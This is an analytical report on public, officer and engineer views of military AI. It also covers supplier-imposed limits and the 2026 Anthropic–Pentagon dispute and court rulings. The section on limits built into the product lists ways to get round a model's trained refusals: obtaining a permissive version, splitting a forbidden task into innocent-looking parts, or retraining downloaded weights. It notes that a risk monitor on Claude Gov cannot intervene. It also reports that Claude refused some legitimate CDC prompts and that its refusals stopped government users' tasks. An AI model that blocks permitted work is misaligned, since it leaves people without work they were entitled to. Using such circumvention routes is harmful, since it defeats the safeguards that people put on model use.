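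The clearest opposition to building autonomous weapons came from researchers, many of whom worked in universities. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted around the world in September and October 2019, 524 completed at least part of the survey. The 17 percent response rate was much higher than in the other two surveys.

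Each researcher considered two of three military applications and said whether they would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on them.

| Military application | Strongly opposed | Average, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Military logistics | 6% | 0.5 |

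About another 16 percent somewhat opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, bringing total opposition to about 74 percent. That total is calculated from a follow-up question, in which 42 percent of opponents, or 31 percent of all respondents, said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organization took up such work (0.31 / 0.42 ≈ 0.74).

Three-quarters of the opponents said they would avoid working on the weapons. A quarter of all respondents said they would speak out publicly or to the media. Fewer than 1 percent of the opponents said they would do nothing.

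Very few of the CSET respondents considered resigning, but their employers were bidding for contracts to supply headsets or weather forecasts, not weapons. The threats to resign in the earlier survey may also have been easy to make, because a professor who says she would resign if her university built autonomous weapons will probably never face that choice.

Published researchers may not share the views of the people who turn research into products. Zhang and colleagues warn that their sample may underrepresent product-focused researchers in industry, and academics were more likely than others to respond. But the pattern of opposition was broadly similar across countries and types of workplace, so universities alone don't explain it.

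Distrust of the military may explain part of the opposition. Researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the American military to shape AI in the public interest at an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3. The American public's average was 1.56 in a 2018 survey. The researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, with averages of 1.74 and 1.06. Someone who distrusts the military may oppose building a weapon for it even if she believes a well-run army could use the weapon lawfully.

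The researchers also attached less importance than the public to managing the risks of US-China competition over AI (1.77 against 2.52 on another scale from 0 to 3). This seems to conflict with RAND's finding that most engineers saw China as a serious threat. However, Zhang and colleagues suspect that some respondents considered the risk real but doubted that technology companies and governments could reduce it through careful management. Many of the researchers also lived outside the United States.

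### How employers attract different engineers

The results of these surveys differ partly because of where the respondents worked. Missile designers accepted lethal work when they took the job, but people who join a search engine company usually haven't had to think about it.

Five established contractors (Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman) receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract obligations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Their industry is an obvious place to work for engineers who have served in the military or want to support it. The large share of veterans among RAND's contractor respondents is consistent with this.

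Commercial technology firms mostly hire people to work on products unrelated to war. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, told Fortune (2026) that it was not surprising that people working on a general-purpose technology felt uneasy when their work contributed to military targeting. They had not necessarily expected to work for a defense contractor. When a company changes its policy on military work, many of its employees will have joined under the old one.

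Newer defense companies compete for some of the same programmers but tell them plainly what the work is for. In August 2020, the chief executive of Palantir, a data-analysis company with military customers, wrote that the company shared fewer and fewer of the technology sector's values and had "chosen sides". Engineers who disliked that message could apply elsewhere, so defense start-ups have a good chance of attracting people who approve of their work, though no survey of their employees' views was found.

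AI laboratories build general-purpose models that can later become part of a military system. Some of their engineers probably chose their employer because it limits military use, and others because they wanted to work on the most advanced models. A laboratory's usage policy is weak evidence of its engineers' opinions, since executives and lawyers help write it too.

Working with the military may also change what engineers think of it. Aiken and colleagues found that people whose employers had held Pentagon contracts were more positive about such projects, especially if they had worked on one. Familiarity may have reassured them, or the strongest objectors may have avoided those jobs. Some respondents said that concerns about the Pentagon had influenced where they worked. Researchers have the same difficulty separating experience from self-selection in explaining why officers lean Republican.

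The differences between employers can be exaggerated. Edwards reported that RAND found similarities in attitudes across its three groups, whose views on foreign threats were close. But even a modest difference over lethal work matters, because the Pentagon can choose its suppliers. If 71 percent of engineers are uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force, a company can still staff a project from the other 29 percent, so the average engineer's opinion may have little influence on the finished weapon.

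### Whether activists speak for their colleagues

The public hears most about engineers who protest. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war." Taken literally, that was a minority position among American AI professionals two years later. Fewer than a quarter of CSET's respondents felt negative about Pentagon-funded AI projects in general, and most of RAND's were comfortable with many military uses.

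The protesters' narrower demand, that Google leave Project Maven, had more support. Fifty-nine percent of the machine learning researchers backed the company's decision not to renew the contract, and only 9 percent opposed it. The researchers came from many organizations and countries, so the result doesn't show what most people at Google wanted, but it does suggest that the activists had considerable support in their profession, including from people who accepted other military work.

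During the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's limits, employees of rival companies signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", opposing the use of AI in domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, reported 691 signatures from Google and 96 from OpenAI at one point in the campaign.

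If opinion has not changed much since the earlier surveys, the signers of 2026 seem closer to their colleagues on autonomous weapons than the signers of 2018 were on military work in general. The evidence for similar agreement on surveillance is weaker. Only 20 percent of the machine learning researchers strongly opposed work on surveillance tools, but the question was about tools for intelligence agencies and did not specify domestic mass surveillance.

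The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many people agree. The 691 people who signed were a small part of Google's workforce, but employees can share a view without wanting their names on a public letter. The drop from more than 3,000 signatures in 2018 also does not prove that opposition has faded. Nolan told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers' influence and made it harder for them to organize. Those conditions may also make some workers less willing to sign.

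Engineers can disagree with their employer without saying so. In the CSET experiment, the most common response to the headset contracts was to avoid working on the project, and far fewer people considered public protest or resignation. An engineer who quietly avoids a project doesn't appear in a count of signatures, and her manager may know only that she asked for a different assignment.

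## Where the three groups disagree, and what each disagreement means for oversight

No researcher appears to have asked the public, officers and engineers the same questions about military AI, so comparing the three groups means using separate surveys from different years. Most of the samples are American. The largest is the 3,128 adults Gallup polled in spring 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), and the smallest is about 100 officers at two war colleges.

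| Issue | Who answered, and when | Question, in brief | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous killing | 2,200 US adults, March 2026 | Should a human have to approve lethal force? | 72% in favor | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| | 111 US national security practitioners, April–July 2026 | Which red lines would you propose? | 56% chose no lethal autonomy without human authorization | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
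| | 1,178 engineers and other technical staff, December 2020–April 2021 | How comfortable are you with AI using lethal force unsupervised? | 71% uncomfortable | RAND |
| A rival's weapons | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Should the US develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | 39% in favor, 53% if other countries do so first | Vigers and Lall |
| | About 100 US officers, October 2023 | How much do you trust this system? | Adoption by a rival made hardly any difference | Lushenko |
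| | 160 US AI professionals, March–May 2020 | Would greater foreign threats make you more willing to do Pentagon work? | Yes for 40% of those positive about such work and 9% of those negative | Aiken and colleagues |
| Decision support | 1,397 US adults, March 2026 | Should the military use AI "to select military targets"? | 36% in favor, 51% against | Quinnipiac |
| | The 111 practitioners | Where does AI offer the military most? | 61% chose intelligence analysis and threat assessment | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
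| | RAND's 1,178 respondents | How comfortable are you with AI that recommends lethal force? | Significant concerns | RAND |
| Suppliers' limits | 1,976 US adults, February 2026 | May AI companies restrict use, or must they give the military full access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access | ITIF |
| | 524 machine learning researchers, September–October 2019 | Was Google right to leave Project Maven? | 59% in favor, 9% against | Zhang and colleagues |

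The table has no data for officers on the last issue because no published survey seems to have asked them about it. It also doesn't cover how much human control is enough. Pollsters asked whether a person should approve an attack, but not what that person should have to know or do first.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

On human approval of lethal force, the public's 72 percent is 16 points above the practitioners' 56 percent. If both were random samples, the standard error of that difference would be

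√(0.72 × 0.28 / 2,200 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 111) ≈ 0.048,

or about 5 points, nearly all of it from the smaller sample. The gap is 3.3 standard errors, so chance alone would produce one this large only about once in a thousand tries. The usual 95 percent range for the true gap would run from about 7 to 25 points.

This calculation accounts only for sampling error. The adults answered a question about a rule, whereas the practitioners picked from a list of red lines for preventing escalation or large-scale harm, with the options always in the same order. Differences in wording alone can create a gap of this size. When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the same 2,200 adults whether AI weapons should ever decide on their own to take a life, 57 percent said no. That is 15 points below the public's figure for human approval and within a point of the practitioners' figure.

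The practitioners also weren't a random sample. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations and received 111 responses. If 80 percent of the 239 people who didn't respond would have chosen the red line, the share among everyone invited would be 72 percent, the same as the public's. If 40 percent would have chosen it, the share would be 45 percent. So the two surveys don't show whether practitioners are more willing than voters to let machines kill.

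### Studies that asked two groups the same questions

*Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers gave the same story to 239 Dutch defense ministry employees and 294 civilians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

In the story, an armed drone is protecting a supply convoy near Mosul, Iraq, when it detects a car approaching at high speed. The drone identifies the driver as a known insurgent and attacks, killing the four people in the car and five children playing nearby. Some respondents read that a human operated the drone, some that it was autonomous, and some that it was autonomous and had weighed the pros and cons of several options by itself. Everyone then rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

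| Statement | Ministry staff | Online civilians |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's actions worry me | 53 if human-operated, 67–72 if autonomous | 58 if human-operated, 66–70 if autonomous |
| The drone can be trusted to act correctly in future | 41 if human-operated, 30 if autonomous | 40–43, no clear difference |
| The drone's actions respect human dignity | 36 if human-operated, 24–28 if autonomous | 29–31, no clear difference |
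| The drone is to blame | 23 if human-operated, 15–18 if autonomous | 29 if human-operated, 49–50 if autonomous |

The civilians and the ministry staff both worried more about the autonomous drone than about the human-operated one, although the two drones did exactly the same thing. Only the ministry staff trusted the autonomous drone less. The civilians blamed it more than the human-operated drone, while the ministry staff blamed it less.

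The ministry staff may have taken "the drone" to include any crew, and seen little sense in blaming a machine by itself. But Verdiesen (2020), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, found that they didn't regard the autonomous drone as a mere tool, since they credited even the basic autonomous version with more capacity for thought, goal-setting and free will than the human-operated drone. She had expected no difference.

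Verdiesen and colleagues warn against comparing the two samples directly. Of the 239 ministry respondents, 90 were civilians and only 12 were not men, and the online group was not representative of the Dutch public. In the ministry sample, 32 more people completed the basic autonomous version than the human-operated one. Verdiesen suspects that some people expected a survey about autonomous weapons and quit when they got a story about a human-operated drone, though a software fault could also explain the gap. She recommends repeating the study with a representative sample of Dutch civilians. The shared worry about autonomous drones is therefore a firmer result than the split over blame, which needs another test.

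An older American poll, Carpenter's 2013 survey on autonomous weapons and a campaign to ban them, has a different weakness. It found the most opposition to the weapons among active-duty troops, but it can only have included a few of them. Galliott and Wyatt also criticized her wording as leading and emotive. But according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*, she asked half the sample about "lethal robots" and the other half about weapons in dry military language, and the answers barely differed.

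Some of Carpenter's respondents opposed the ban campaign because they thought only the military should decide. One wrote, "Let those who want the ban be the ones who fight in person." If her small military sample was typical, they were deferring to a group that liked the weapons even less than the public did, so voters who leave a decision to the military may be wrong about what it wants.

A better design is feasible. For Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024), YouGov asked 750 active-duty troops and veterans and 750 members of the general population the same questions about nuclear weapons. Researchers could do the same for military AI and add a sample of engineers.

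### Autonomous killing

The three groups agree more than they disagree. Most of the public, practitioners and engineers in these surveys objected to machines that kill without human approval. The practitioners also ranked fully autonomous lethal systems second among the risks of military AI, so the 56 percent who chose the red line may understate their concern. The evidence is strong for the American public, fairly good for engineers (though several years old) and weak for the officer corps. The war-college officers rated their trust in fully autonomous systems slightly above the middle of the scale, and Australian trainee officers split almost evenly on whether they would deploy alongside such robots.

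People can agree on a rule without agreeing on its exceptions, so oversight requires someone to decide where the exceptions end. RAND's engineers were comfortable with AI using force to intercept unmanned weapons, and few voters would want a ship's crew to approve every shot at an incoming missile. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons.

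Suppose a new policy let weapons fire without human approval "in defense of a base". Officials might first apply it to drones flying at the fence, then to the truck that launched them, and finally to any similar truck within twenty miles. At each step, a defense secretary could truthfully say that human approval remained the general rule. A poll showing 72 percent support for that rule would not help legislators decide which step went too far.

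### A rival's weapons

Public support for autonomous weapons depends heavily on what other countries do. Axios reports that when Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had built these weapons first, the share who strongly supported an American program rose by 13 points to 25 percent. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, found that support for the weapons was highly correlated with seeing other countries as competitors. Support was also correlated with liking AI in general and viewing militarism favorably.

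The enemy's identity had no significant effect in the four-country experiment that Peace Research Center Prague describes, so whether a rival has the weapons may matter more than what kind of enemy it is.

National security practitioners take the rivalry between the United States and China seriously but don't treat it only as a reason to build AI faster. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 54 percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the two countries, and 7 percent expected it to lower that risk. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed.

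Machine learning researchers were less concerned than the public about managing US-China competition, but their answers varied with where they had studied. On Zhang and colleagues' 0-to-3 scale, those with undergraduate degrees from China rated the issue's importance at 2.26, and those with degrees from Europe rated it at 1.59. Laboratory staff may therefore respond to talk of an arms race quite differently from the voters around them.

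Gallup found a large shift in a large sample, which is fairly strong evidence that a rival's weapons change public opinion. The evidence that the public is more easily moved than officers or engineers is weak because the three studies measured different things: Gallup asked about developing a weapon, Lushenko measured trust in one, and Aiken and colleagues asked about willingness to work for the Pentagon.

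Oversight is harder because public consent can rest on a threat that officials describe. Voters can't inspect a Chinese drone factory, so they learn about it from the officials who want money for an American one, and much of the supporting intelligence is secret. In the principal-agent account, agents can use what they know to hide how they do the job, but here officials could also use it to change what the public, their principal, wants.

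Officials can sway public opinion without lying, by choosing which fear to talk about. In a poll described in an ITIF memo (2026), 54 percent of adults were very concerned about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement, and 53 percent about other nations using military AI against the United States. Democrats were more worried about the weapons (63 percent against 55) and Republicans about other nations (55 against 49).

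Consent of this kind should lapse if the threat turns out to be smaller than officials said. But by then the weapon will already exist, and a contractor and a military unit will have good reasons to keep it, so legislators need to examine the intelligence before they pay for the weapon.

### How far to rely on decision support

The practitioners see decision support as one of AI's main military benefits, but many say that people must check its output. RAND's engineers worried about software that recommends lethal force. The public's view is unclear, since Americans opposed letting AI "select" targets in one survey but gave fairly high ratings to AI that "identifies" them in another. According to Axios, Gallup found that 41 percent of Americans expected AI to help detect military threats and 38 percent expected it to improve intelligence.

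People's behavior may be more informative than their opinions. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and to 702 members of the public in nine countries in 2022. For the public sample, they chose young people who had attended university so that they resembled the cadets. Each person had a few seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could change their own.

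In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that it was still being tested, while the amount of testing made almost no difference to the public.

The cadets started out better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the cadets followed wrong advice less often even after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

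The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The cadets received AI advice in 44 percent of their 1,180 easier rounds, or about 519, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

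The evidence on decision support is weak where it matters most. The experiment suggests that trained officers may rely on AI more sensibly than voters would, but it had cadets identify pictures of aircraft, which is very different from working in a targeting cell in wartime. The opinion polls don't show clearly what voters would allow.

Decision-support systems are difficult to oversee because they can comply fully with a rule that humans must approve attacks, while the most important choice may be how sure the software must be before it lists someone as a possible target. Commanders can make that choice without telling the public. Kahn and colleagues discuss Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to help identify suspected fighters. Early reports said that its operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's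 use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, giving the operators more time would not have changed the standard they were applying.

A general instruction to distrust the software wouldn't solve this. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes, an American warship, correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its output and shot the plane down. Legislators need to know how often the software and its users are wrong, separately and together, before they can judge whether the military relies on the software too much or too little.

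### What counts as adequate human control

People who agree that a human should be in control may have different arrangements in mind. A voter may picture an officer who studies the evidence and then decides. The Finnish officers' answers left it unclear whether they wanted a human in the loop or on the loop. An engineer may regard a working stop button as control. No survey has asked all three groups to choose between such arrangements, so the extent of their disagreement is unknown.

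The problem grows as software speeds up the work. Kahn and colleagues describe how twenty people in the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to find targets about as well as a 2003 Iraq War cell of more than 2,000 people. If the time spent checking each target shrank by the same factor of about a hundred, an hour's review would take 36 seconds.

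Software can replace the searching and typing without reducing the checking. But a legislator who knows only that a person approved each target can't tell which kind of work the military cut. Human approval can then satisfy 72 percent of voters even if it is close to nominal in practice. To find out, someone outside the chain of command would have to examine how long reviewers took, what evidence they saw and how often they rejected a target.

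Some of the pressure for speed comes from civilians. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Only 2 percent of the practitioners in their study strongly favored speed over safety, while 12 percent strongly favored safety. On this question, political leaders may be further from the practitioners than the practitioners are from the public. Feaver's argument that civilians have a right to be wrong would still support the leaders' authority to set the pace, but it would not entitle them to tell voters that human control is unchanged if reviewers no longer have time to exercise it.

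The Dutch results also suggest that the public and the defense ministry may want different things from an investigation if only the public blames an autonomous drone for killing children. Voters might be satisfied when the military withdraws the drone, which could let the officer who chose its settings, or the official who approved its use on a road near a village, escape scrutiny. Verdiesen and colleagues asked only about the drone, so respondents who blamed it may have blamed people as well.

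### Whether a supplier may set limits

When 2026 polls offered a direct choice, more Americans favored letting AI companies restrict military use than favored giving the military full access. The polls are good evidence about the public at one moment in a partisan dispute. The machine learning researchers largely supported Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, but this is only indirect evidence about engineers, since approving of one company's decision to leave a project is different from wanting suppliers to control how the military uses what it has bought. Almost the only evidence about officers is one poll's figures for military families, which include many people who have never served.

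Support for limits is greater when people don't have to side with a company. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether the military itself should adopt safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons with no human oversight. Sixty-six percent said yes and 18 percent said no. Only 41 percent of the same people had wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards with a company that refused to allow those uses. The two questions offered different answer options, but the results suggest many people care more about having the limits than about who imposes them.

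Slim majorities of the practitioners chose red lines against lethal autonomy without human authorization and against AI in mass surveillance, the two uses at issue in the Anthropic dispute. Yet in written comments to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, some worried that officials rely so much on what companies tell them that the companies can steer policy toward their own profit. An officer could easily support the limits Anthropic wants but object to Anthropic setting them.

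Engineers and the public also have similar ideas about whom to trust instead. The researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues rated scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations highest, at above 2 out of 3. In the ITIF poll, the public most often chose an independent scientific or ethics board, though only 22 percent did so.

Voters have no control over a supplier's limits on military AI, even when most of them agree with those limits. A company that refuses to let its model run autonomous weapons may be doing what two-thirds of Americans would like. But its executives could drop that limit next year to win a contract, or add one that most voters would oppose, such as a ban on using the model for missile defense, and voters couldn't remove them for either decision. If the government instead forces the company to give up its limits and adopts none of its own, the voters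 who wanted the limit on autonomous weapons lose it without a vote by their representatives.

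## How companies and engineers impose their own limits

Engineers and their employers can limit a military AI system by building a limit into the product, writing it into the contract, protesting as a group or resigning. None of these gives them the final say, because the military can usually buy from someone else and can sometimes ignore a limit without the supplier finding out.

### Limits built into the product

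A design default is what a system does unless someone changes the setting. If engineers ship a drone set to return home when it loses its radio link, the customer can remove that limit by changing the setting.

A trained refusal is harder to remove because it comes from billions of numbers inside the model, with no single rule for a customer to delete. Engineers create it by rewarding the model during training for declining certain requests, until it does so fairly reliably. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how Anthropic uses training to restrict its model, Claude. The company has disabled some tasks, such as making chemical or nuclear weapons, and trains Claude to follow a set of written principles that it calls a constitution.

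A refusal trained into a model works even on a classified network that the supplier can't see, but it can also block work that the supplier doesn't want to stop. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Judge Rita Lin described the incident in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

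The simplest way around a refusal is to ask the supplier for a more permissive version. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, which Anthropic makes for national security customers. The commercial version's safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor scores prompts for risk, but it can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores.

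A customer can also divide a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts. A model that refuses to choose a target might still count the trucks on a road and estimate which ones are military. If that fails, the customer can switch to another company's model, or download a model's weights and retrain it until it stops refusing.

### Limits written into the contract

A usage policy can forbid things that a model would do if asked, but it depends on the customer to comply. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court called it "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude. The company would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak, a news report or the customer. It could then have objected, sued or ended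 the contract.

Customers can also read the terms narrowly. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely". (The Department of War is the current administration's name for the Department of Defense.) A drone that attacks by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it may not meet that description. Most Americans in the polls wanted a person to approve lethal force beforehand, so Anthropic's limit could be looser than they wanted.

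A customer who dislikes the terms can refuse to sign them and buy elsewhere.

### Protest and resignation

When employees protest together, they put pressure on their employer rather than the military. This works best when the company needs them for its other products, as Google did in 2018. After its employees protested, Google left the Pentagon's Project Maven and pledged not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the program with other suppliers.

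In February 2025 Google removed the pledge. Its revised principles no longer rule out weapons but call for human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The protesters had won a change in company policy, which executives could reverse without consulting them.

An engineer who resigns can delay a project if few other people understand it, and a senior engineer's resignation may also attract publicity. But her employer can hire a replacement who has no objection to the work, and her colleagues lose someone who might have argued against the next contract. If enough objectors leave, later protests become less likely.

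### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to Pentagon staff. According to the district court, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

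Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then made the demand a general policy. In an AI strategy dated January 9 (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He also rejected models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers, which extended the policy from contract terms to training. He told program managers to buy systems with parts that other companies could replace quickly, making it easier to drop a supplier.

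*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy, points out that the new contract language makes the government responsible for managing the risks. It also criticizes Hegseth for treating testing and other oversight as obstacles that officials may waive. Some suppliers may welcome the clause, since a company that has given up its own limits can more easily blame the customer for misuse.

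Amodei gave different reasons for his two exclusions. He agreed that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but said that today's AI models weren't reliable enough to run them and would endanger troops and civilians. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help make these systems more reliable.

He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not have answered his objection. Unlike the weapons exclusion, which could lapse as models improve, the surveillance exclusion depends more on what Congress does.

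Pentagon officials thought Anthropic was claiming a veto. When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", according to an account the government did not dispute. But he said the department had many other vendors, and that they would never hold veto power over it.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Both accounts could be accurate. An offer to grant exceptions may have seemed flexible to Anthropic's negotiators, but a commander under attack would not want to wait for a company to reply.

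Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might be sabotaged, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the switch.

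At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He wrote that decisions about how the military fights belonged to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also forbade companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives," should decide the fate of the armed forces.

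### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: its technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's.

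OpenAI's published contract wording is weaker than the company's red line on weapons. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but may not use it to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". American policy does not require a human in the loop, so this clause leaves the Pentagon free to use the system in any autonomous weapon for which no rule requires human control.

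OpenAI says its contract with the Pentagon holds the department to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if they change later. The published text gives a date for the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but only in the testing requirement. The clause on human control refers to law and policy without a date, so the parties could disagree about whether a later version applies.

OpenAI has more control over the Pentagon's access to its model. It runs the model in the cloud instead of handing over a copy, keeps its own safety software in place, and has security-cleared staff working with the government. It argues that the model can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because that would require running it on the weapon. This seems right for a drone that has lost its radio link. But a drone that is still connected could in principle receive a target from a model in a distant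 data center, and OpenAI would then depend on its software and staff to notice that use.

On March 2 OpenAI announced a revision that mainly concerned surveillance. The new wording prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services.

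Amodei had raised the same concern about purchased data four days earlier and pointed out that buying it is legal. The Pentagon therefore seems to have accepted a limit on something the law allows, despite its policy of "any lawful use". Because the restriction uses words such as "deliberate", it may not cover information about Americans that the system collects by accident. The new wording added nothing about weapons.

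Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a message to his staff that leaked to the press. He later apologized for the tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said the message did not reflect his considered views.

The agreement also divided OpenAI's staff. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over the deal in March, but her departure did not undo it. Employees of OpenAI and Google had already signed the "We Will Not Be Divided" letter, and some of them later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

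In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's measures would discourage professional debate among the people who best understand the technology. Judge Lin cited their brief when she considered whether the measures would deter people from speaking. The engineers therefore had some influence on the case, but the letter and briefs did not stop their employers from selling to the Pentagon.

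Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The brief is rare but weak evidence of what officers think about the dispute, because the signers chose to take part, have left the service, and could oppose the government's punishment of Anthropic without wanting suppliers to set limits.

### The designation in court

The Pentagon's formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. Amodei read it as applying only to the use of Claude in work under Pentagon contracts, which was much narrower than Hegseth's public order. The Pentagon relied on two laws that had to be challenged in different courts, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in California and petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

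The courts disagreed from the beginning. On March 26 Judge Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the first law. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the second law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the circuit court as weighing a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active conflict. The two courts' final rulings, a month apart, also conflicted.

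| | District court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether the process was fair | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
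| Outcome | Measures unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin held that Congress wrote the first law to stop covert acts such as hacking, and that openly insisting on contract terms was not such an act. She also doubted that the Pentagon feared sabotage. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years while granting Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

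The D.C. Circuit majority focused on whether Claude would work when the military needed it. Anthropic admitted building restrictions into the model, and these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation then under way. That dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

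The California record makes that dispute look less serious. In a conversation with a software vendor, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Michael identified no attempt to stop it. Before the government acted, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The evidence in the California case that the government was punishing Anthropic is strong, particularly since Trump and Hegseth announced the measures on social media before officials had prepared the legal findings. But the appeals court's concern about reliability was reasonable, because a military planner has to care whether a model might refuse a task, whatever the supplier's motives. That risk is a good reason to buy a different model but a much weaker reason to label the supplier a potential saboteur, since the Pentagon could have ended the contract in the ordinary way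 and Anthropic had offered to help.

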